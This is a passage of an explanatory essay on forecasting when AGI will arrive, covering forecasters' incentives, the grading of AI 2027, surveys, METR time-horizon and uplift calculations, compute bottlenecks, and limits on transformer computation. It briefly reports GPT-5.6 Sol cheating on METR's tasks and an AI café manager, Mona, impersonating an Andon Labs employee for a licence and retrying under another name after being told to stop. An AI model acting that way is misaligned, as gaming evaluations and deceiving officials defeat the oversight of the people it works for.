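
In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that researchers they respected at AI companies kept predicting, both publicly and privately, that AI research would be automated sooner than the group expected. The group gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expected it to take longer. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have listened earlier, and asks why anyone needed three people from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

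People can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but the trial is still a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

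### Money, causes and who gets heard

Several of the sceptics among the nine are founders who benefit if investors believe transformers will stall, because that belief is a reason to fund something else. Aschenbrenner's fund, by contrast, does well if money keeps flowing into AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending is poor independent evidence that the forecasts are right. A company might also spend heavily because it fears a rival will reach AGI first, however likely it thinks AGI is.

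Campaigners have a different stake in these forecasts. In the post that moved its forecast to 2027, the AI Futures Project also said that pausing or slowing frontier development was "incredibly urgent". An early date makes that plea more pressing and attracts more attention than a late one.

Selection may matter more than any of these motives. People who choose a career in AI tend to be optimistic about it. Researchers who think their lab is on the right track and in safe hands have little reason to leave, so people who think the approach is wrong and people who think it is dangerously close to working are probably both overrepresented among those who do. A former employee who expects AGI around 2040, and has neither a company nor a cause to promote, is unlikely to be interviewed for three hours on a podcast. The nine are the people journalists quote, so they are far from a random sample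 of those who left.

None of this refutes anyone's argument. LeCun set out his case against text prediction in a 2022 paper, while he was still at Meta and before he had a start-up to fund. If Aschenbrenner's extrapolation is wrong, the error is in his figures or his assumptions, and a critic can find it without knowing that he runs a fund. Motive deserves more weight when a listener has to take the speaker's word for something, such as an unpublished result or the mood inside a lab. Even then, it's hard to know which way to correct. Anthropic's public wording in August gave a more modest impression than its private report, although AI companies are usually suspected of exaggerating.

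### How *AI 2027* has held up

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, so the closest thing to a track record is how well people predicted the steps towards it. *AI 2027* contains enough dated numerical predictions to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gave each one a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. If the scenario predicted that a figure would be reached in six months and it took eight, the pace would be 0.75.

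Their headline result of about 65% depended on how they averaged the predictions. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave overall figures of 58–66%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want that subject to dominate. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In July they raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. On 16 August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

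| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened, by the authors' account |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading lab 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
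| Leading lab secure against crime syndicates and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Not achieved |

The scenario predicted the general direction of events well. It said that in 2025 coding agents would take over substantial work while consumer assistants struggled to find users, and the AI Futures Project judged both predictions broadly right. AI helped less with the rest of AI research than the scenario predicted. By August 2026 the authors considered their forecast of public attention their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise.

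The authors deserve credit for publishing all this, including the embarrassing parts, but they also chose how to measure progress. The length of coding tasks that AI can handle grew at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when measured against the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, but at 0.66 times when measured against the graph they originally showed readers, which contained an error. The August grading also dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that *AI 2027* had got badly wrong and some predictions about computing power that had mostly been right. Readers can't tell how much of the rise from 65% came from actual progress and how much from the changed list of predictions.

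Some of the "actual" values are the authors' own estimates too. The low grade for how much AI speeds up research, 17%, drew criticism on Second Thoughts, a blog on AI. A project member replied that the grade was low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the initial speed-up.

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes a tracker that sorts predictions into six levels, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable". Its maker has no connection with the AI 2027 project but uses the project's own gradings as a reference point where possible, so the tracker is only a partial check.

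The grade may already be out of date on the AI-driven speed-up, the measure that matters most for the scenario. If METR's estimates are right, the speed-up in November was five months ahead of the pace *AI 2027* predicted.

### Misses in both directions

The other records are mixed. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an outside review of Aschenbrenner's essays, marks him wrong for predicting that secret algorithms would give American labs a durable lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It rates his prediction that AI could do a researcher's job by 2027 as "open". The annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among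 69, most of which covered only the year ahead.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with help from the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by half.

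Some sceptics' predictions have clearly failed. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that a model trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, scores rose from about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of that rise may reflect test questions that leaked into the training data, but it's hard to argue that progress had stalled.

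More careful forecasters were wrong too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes its forecaster's earlier expectation that AI would manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test suite when the results were easy to check. The actual factor was around 20.

A probability forecast is harder to prove wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous maths problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. If AI solves one by then, that won't refute a forecast of 30%, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. It will favour a forecaster who said 81% over one who said 30% by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1, and probably by more if the solution comes early.

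### Surveys and prediction platforms

Larger groups avoid some of the problems of relying on nine well-known people. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its own survey in March 2025. Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus, where *When will the first general AI system be devised* is among the best-known questions.

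| Source | Date | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same survey | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AAAI | March 2025 | 475 respondents | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
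| Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | Expert panel | How large will AI's effects be by 2040? | Median: comparable to a "technology of the century" |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | When will someone announce a single system that passes a set of demanding tests? | 15 April 2030 |

The two AI Impacts answers can't both be right. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could take over every occupation. Yet the medians are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date also covers the time needed to put machines to work, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. It seems more likely that they pictured a list of tasks for one question and a surgeon or a judge for the other. Even with the same definition, different framings of the question moved the answer by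 10 to 15 years. The median for "every task" had been 2060 only a year earlier. All of these answers are now at least three years old.

The AAAI result concerns a method and contains no date, so it doesn't imply that AGI is far away. Chollet could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI around 2030. Each respondent's answer also depends on what they took "current approaches" to include in early 2025, when reinforcement learning on checkable problems was still fairly new.

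The Metaculus question has the most precise wording. Manifold's copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces the criteria, which include a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which human judges try to identify the machine. The copy has shown an expected year of 2036, but this is an average, and a small chance of dates near 2100 pulls an average well past the median.

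The crowd's forecast has shifted by decades even though the question is precisely worded. The median was around 2070 in 2020, when Matthew Barnett wrote the question, and October 2033 in October 2025. Earlier in 2026 it was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, whose tests include exploring every room of an old video game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for that question, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed without an announcement of such a system, and a later Metaculus forecast was September 2027.

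The shift towards earlier dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources influence one another. The Metaculus page lists the AI Futures Project's November post among the key factors for its question, and both that post and Christiano's new forecast drew on METR's report. Much of the agreement among these three on an early date therefore comes from one investigation, whose best evidence is secret.

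### What nobody can check yet

Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal and any specific date a weak one. Language models wrote most of their review's first draft, and the authors thank Kokotajlo, among others, for comments, but they checked the references themselves and the gaps they describe are real. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' dates for human-level AI looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Experts have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked. The near dates forecast in 2026 at least break that pattern.

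Good forecasters build their records on events a few months away, and that skill may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive. AI researchers know the technology but usually have no forecasting record, and there is no evidence on which group to trust more. In one tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of organised debate. Individuals or small teams built most of the influential forecasting models, and other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results. Forecasts can also change what they predict, by drawing in money and talent or by prompting governments to step in.

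Some of the forecasts can be checked by January 2028, when it should be fairly clear whether an AI company has a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project thinks such a system is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz puts the probability below 50%, though "not so far under". If those views correspond to, say, 55% and 45%, the system's arrival would favour the project's forecast over his by only 11 to 9.

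## How is a near date for AGI calculated?

The case for a near date has four steps. AI companies train models with more computing power and better algorithms each year, and the models become more capable. Capable models then take over part of AI research, so better models arrive sooner. The growth in computing power has been steady for at least a decade and is fairly easy to measure. The later steps have a much shorter record, and most of the disagreement about dates comes from them.

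### Counting orders of magnitude

In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan reported that a language model's prediction penalty falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power. Results of this kind became known as scaling laws. When developers struck a good balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text, the average penalty was roughly proportional to

computing power^(−0.05)

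so ten times as much computing power multiplies the penalty by about 0.89. Suppose a model's average penalty is 1.61, the price of giving the right token a 20% probability. Ten times the computing power would lower it to about 1.43, equivalent to a 24% probability, and a thousand times would lower it to 1.14, or 32%. Each further cut of 11% takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. The curve must also level off somewhere, because no model can know in advance whether a writer will say that Anna's glass "broke" or "shattered".

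Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have been highly predictive over limited ranges, though simple versions sometimes break down. But these laws most directly predict the penalty, while a forecaster wants to know about abilities. A change from 20% to 24% doesn't show whether a model can fix a bug or plan an experiment.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner arrived at 2027 by extrapolating from recent progress. He estimated that the computing power behind the largest models was growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms contributed about as much again, because they let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. The product of the two, known as effective compute, was growing about tenfold a year. He made a separate allowance for "unhobbling", changes such as written-out reasoning and tools that let a model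 use abilities it already has. He argued that growth of this kind had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in 2023, and that four more years would bring another jump of the same size.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years. They also cite a newer estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency, which raises the yearly factor to 22.5 and shortens the time to a little over two years.

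The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak part of the argument. GPT-4 knew more law than any high-school student, but unlike a preschooler, it could not remember anything from one conversation to the next. Even if that jump was real, the next four orders of magnitude might not produce another like it. Forecasters have since looked for a measure of ability with meaningful units.

### How long a task can AI finish?

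*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, proposed a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's time, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the AI's success to the human time, which in simplified form is

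chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the AI has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

"Half the time" is an average, and a model's success rate varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Running the model again helps only with the last group. The human times are also for people new to the project. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew the code well might in some cases need only a tenth as long, which would make the AI look less impressive.

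Until mid-2024 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Since then it has doubled about every four months, or eightfold a year. By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR began warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

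In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, which made its horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The interval around the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

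An outside analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks appear shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

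Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the usual assumption that multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the assumption held up fairly well, which is reassuring about the recent trend, but nobody knows yet whether it holds for tasks that take months.

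A forecast needs that range. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to about one. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. Going from one week to 50 takes 5.6 doublings, and at 3.6 months each that is 20 months, so the date would be mid-2028. A three-year requirement would add only six months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add about seven more months if, as in the example above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

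If the trend continues, changing the required task length shifts the calculated date less than one might expect. But Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is broader than METR's tasks, combining about 40 benchmarks from many fields. Combining them is difficult because few models have taken all the tests and the old tests become too easy. The statistical method assigns each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with capability. It then adjusts all these numbers until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. This puts two models that never took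 the same test on one scale, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

According to Wiblin, the index rose at a steady rate from 2022 to 2024 and then two to three times faster after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading model at 161 points and growth at 15 points a year. The points have no natural meaning. The index can show convincingly that one model is better than another, but a claim that progress has doubled also assumes that a point at 160 represents as much progress as a point at 130.

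The autumn's most influential finding is nonetheless based on the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The factor was lower with other developers included. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos in the spring, its own version of the index had already shown six months' progress in three. Wiblin noted in July that progress then returned to its old rate, and suspected a one-off gain from training a much larger model, but METR's later data favour a more lasting change.

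A statistical analysis put the current acceleration at a factor of 1.9, and METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure for how much AI was speeding up AI progress. The 80% is an informed judgement, so the 1.7 is only as reliable as that judgement.

### The August 2026 calculation

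The AI Futures Project's preferred method in August used neither time horizons nor the index directly. It used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolated the excess over 1. They assumed that this excess doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

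Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, which is 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
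|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Of the alternative values, the 3.5 months and the uplift of 4 come from surveys of Anthropic's employees. The 32 is the median in the project's full model, which Kokotajlo lowered because AI can also do coding work in less efficient ways than people would. The 1.04 comes from a later METR study, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this result was too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

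So employees' own estimates affect two of the three inputs. In the surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of the long-term trend when employees answered the later survey. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. For today's uplift he settled on 2, well below the employees' 4 and a little above Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

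People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If employees always report twice the true excess, the doubling time stays the same and the true starting point is one doubling lower, which moves the date only five months later. Exaggeration that grows over time would be a bigger problem. Employees who had just received an exciting new model may have overrated it more than the last one, which would make uplift appear to grow faster than it did.

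The project also ran versions based on time horizons and on the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. But he supplied the inputs to all three, and he and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is some evidence that his opinions are consistent with each other, but weaker evidence that they are right.

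### What changed in November

The August calculation is already out of date, because METR's report on Anthropic implied a faster pace than the one used in the model. In November, Lifland and colleagues turned to the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, and tried several new methods. One method uses "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

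| What the method extends or adjusts | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much more work they get done | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

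The last method deserves the most suspicion. The August model gave such a large speed-up a very low probability, so the forecast depends on the few unusual simulations that matched it. When something happens that a model gave so low a probability, the model's structure may be wrong, and keeping only the simulations that match doesn't fix that. The group looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. When it also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

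Anthropic has published the most direct evidence that the third step of the chain is under way, a graph of how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation changed over time. Extending the graph gives a date of late 2027. That could be too late, because it doesn't allow for any speed-up from the automation itself, or too early, if AI took over the easiest tasks first.

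### Coding is only part of research

Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it 20 times faster. The coding then takes 2% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the whole project is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this to 1.7. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive on schedule and still leave most AI research work to people. Wiblin makes the same point about Anthropic, where Claude wrote 80% of the merged code by mid-2026 and staff who no longer write code spend their time on the remaining work.

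Much of the remaining work is deciding what to try. Anthropic tested Mythos on this using past decisions by its researchers. In handpicked cases where the researchers believed they had gone in the wrong direction, Mythos proposed a better one 64% of the time. Where they thought they had chosen well, it did better only 20% of the time. AI models judged the proposals and could see how each project had turned out.

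A later result is more favourable to AI. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary findings from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests AI, which put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves because of this evaluation, which P-Zero had not yet published. But the tasks had verifiable answers, and a good score on them may not carry over to the work of a research leader, who often has to choose between ideas whose value will take months to become clear.

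AI may not need to match people's foresight. A system with mediocre foresight could try many more ideas and keep the ones that work, if it had enough computing power to run the experiments.

### Will computing power hold research back?

Automation makes progress faster, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how the time needed to double AI's abilities changes. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the one after that three and so on, any number of doublings will fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and note that in real systems some obstacle usually slows growth long before then. If every doubling takes 12 months, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the boost from automation fades.

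*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines this feedback loop with computing power held fixed. Better models have to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more effective research, and the research has to produce better models. METR's report made Davidson much more confident about the first step, but changed his mind less about whether labour alone is enough. Because research had already sped up about twofold without running short of computing power, he rejects the strongest versions of the argument that computing power is a bottleneck, but he thinks a shortage could still appear a little later.

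To argue for such a shortage, Wiblin first notes that shared software lets a researcher do in an afternoon some things that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago, yet progress stayed roughly constant because the remaining problems got harder. Anthropic's research staff also grew from tens to thousands without radically accelerating progress. If AI replaced all of them tomorrow, the AI systems would have to share the same chips. Wiblin doesn't know whether the company would then move twice as fast or twenty times as fast. He also expects AI to use a huge share of the world's chip production by 2030, after which companies could no longer expand by diverting chips from phones and games.

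Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration so far. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that companies also use computing power for experiments, and that growth in this use is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI labour contributed less to the acceleration than METR thought, and progress might slow when growth in the supply of chips slows.

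### From clean tasks to messy ones

Nearly all the trends above come from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task, so measured progress is fastest on the tasks that are easiest to train for. METR itself found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that it scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

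Andon Labs has tested AI on messy work by putting it in charge of real businesses. Wiblin described two of these experiments in July 2026. At a café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona obtained electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and managed them through Slack. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, invented a floor plan for an official application, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

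A San Francisco shop run by Luna, a Claude-based manager, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handled daily operations but did almost no long-term strategic planning. Many cafés and shops run by people also fail, so the losses alone don't prove much. The kind of mistake is more informative, since a competent manager would rarely make one like the egg order.

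AA-Briefcase tests office work on a similar scale. It gives a model thousands of disorganised files and asks it to produce a month's worth of work in fields such as product management. Claude Fable 5, the leading model in July, completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. Yet the same model beat professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, where AI judges preferred the professional's answer less than 5% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a month's work has many parts and failing any one of them means the task doesn't count as complete.

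Newer models still have trouble with tasks where success is a matter of judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of METR's own work and is similar to what an automated AI researcher would have to do.

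A forecast depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is closing. METR has found that time horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though from different starting levels. If the horizon for messy work is 30 times shorter than for software but also doubles every four months, it lags by 4.9 doublings, or about 20 months. If it doubles only once a year, messy work will need almost five years to reach software's current level. As Wiblin points out, there is no common scale for comparing the two rates, and the labs have published little about how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks.

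The gap also matters for what would happen after AI research is automated. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, while a TED-AI would have to match the best people in nearly every field. However good a system is at machine learning, reaching that level may require data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms that it can gather only slowly. The August forecasts relied partly on guesswork for how long this stage would take. Halstead, for instance, capped the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in his simulations at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen obstacles.

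## Is there anything a transformer cannot compute?

If general intelligence required some computation that transformers can't perform, all the trends that suggest AGI is near would eventually flatten. Theorists have found strict limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass, but the leading systems of 2026 usually use many passes to answer a hard question.

### What one pass can do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another. Each pass through GPT-3 runs 96 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or two thousand. A longer prompt increases the parallel computation within each layer, but not the number of layers.

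Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a certain kind can solve. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a threshold. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and the longest path from input to output must stay the same length. TC⁰ includes many useful problems, such as adding, multiplying and dividing long numbers.

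A transformer probably cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of deduction in one pass. Suppose a prompt lists some facts and a thousand rules of the form "if A and B are true, then C is true", and asks whether Z follows. The model may need C to derive D, and D to derive E, so the obvious method applies the rules one after another. This is a version of Horn-clause satisfiability, and nobody has found a way to solve it in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Most complexity theorists conjecture that there isn't one. If they are right, no transformer can solve every case of the problem in one pass.

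More training wouldn't remove the limit, because it holds even for the best possible weights. More precise arithmetic wouldn't either. The original proof let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical. Merrill and Sabharwal also suspect that any design that is as easy to run in parallel has similar limits. If they are right, replacing the transformer with something equally fast to train wouldn't avoid them.

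However, the theorem concerns exact solutions to problems of unlimited size, and it can be misleading about problems of ordinary size. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps two cups. Following the ball through any number of swaps also lies outside TC⁰, if another standard conjecture is true. But a network could combine consecutive swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That reduces a thousand swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. GPT-3 would have enough layers even if each round took nine.

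### What writing adds

Chain of thought removes the cap on rounds, since every written token brings another pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can use these passes to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find what is on a given square of the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the last token that recorded a change there. It can therefore carry out any number of the machine's steps by writing that many tokens.

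| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About n | About 1,000 | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as following the ball |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Every problem in P, and no others |

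P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The puzzle with a thousand rules is in P. A model could check every rule, write down any new conclusion, and repeat. There are at most a thousand conclusions to add, so a million written checks are enough. Some problems lie outside P, such as finding the best move in a version of chess played on boards of any size, but ordinary computers can't solve those in polynomial time either.

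The proof uses a somewhat idealised transformer. Its attention divides the weight equally among the top-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, no token attends to itself, and the network can rescale selected parts of a vector separately. The arithmetic also becomes slightly more precise as the text gets longer. A later result by Li and colleagues, summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), shows that chain of thought lets a transformer with few layers solve inherently sequential problems even without this growing precision. The theory also assumes unlimited room to write. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that a real context window has a fixed size, such as 256,000 tokens. A million written checks wouldn't fit, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

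The two theorems also differ in what they imply about real models. The limit on a single pass holds for every setting of the weights, so it applies to every trained model. The chain-of-thought result shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof uses hand-constructed weights, which ordinary training may never find.

### Do small errors add up to failure?

Even a model that can represent the right procedure may slip while carrying it out. LeCun (2024) used this possibility to argue, in slides for a talk at Harvard, that language models are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

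(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. At 0.1% this rises to 90%, but it falls to 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model write about ten times as much before it reaches the same risk of failure, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

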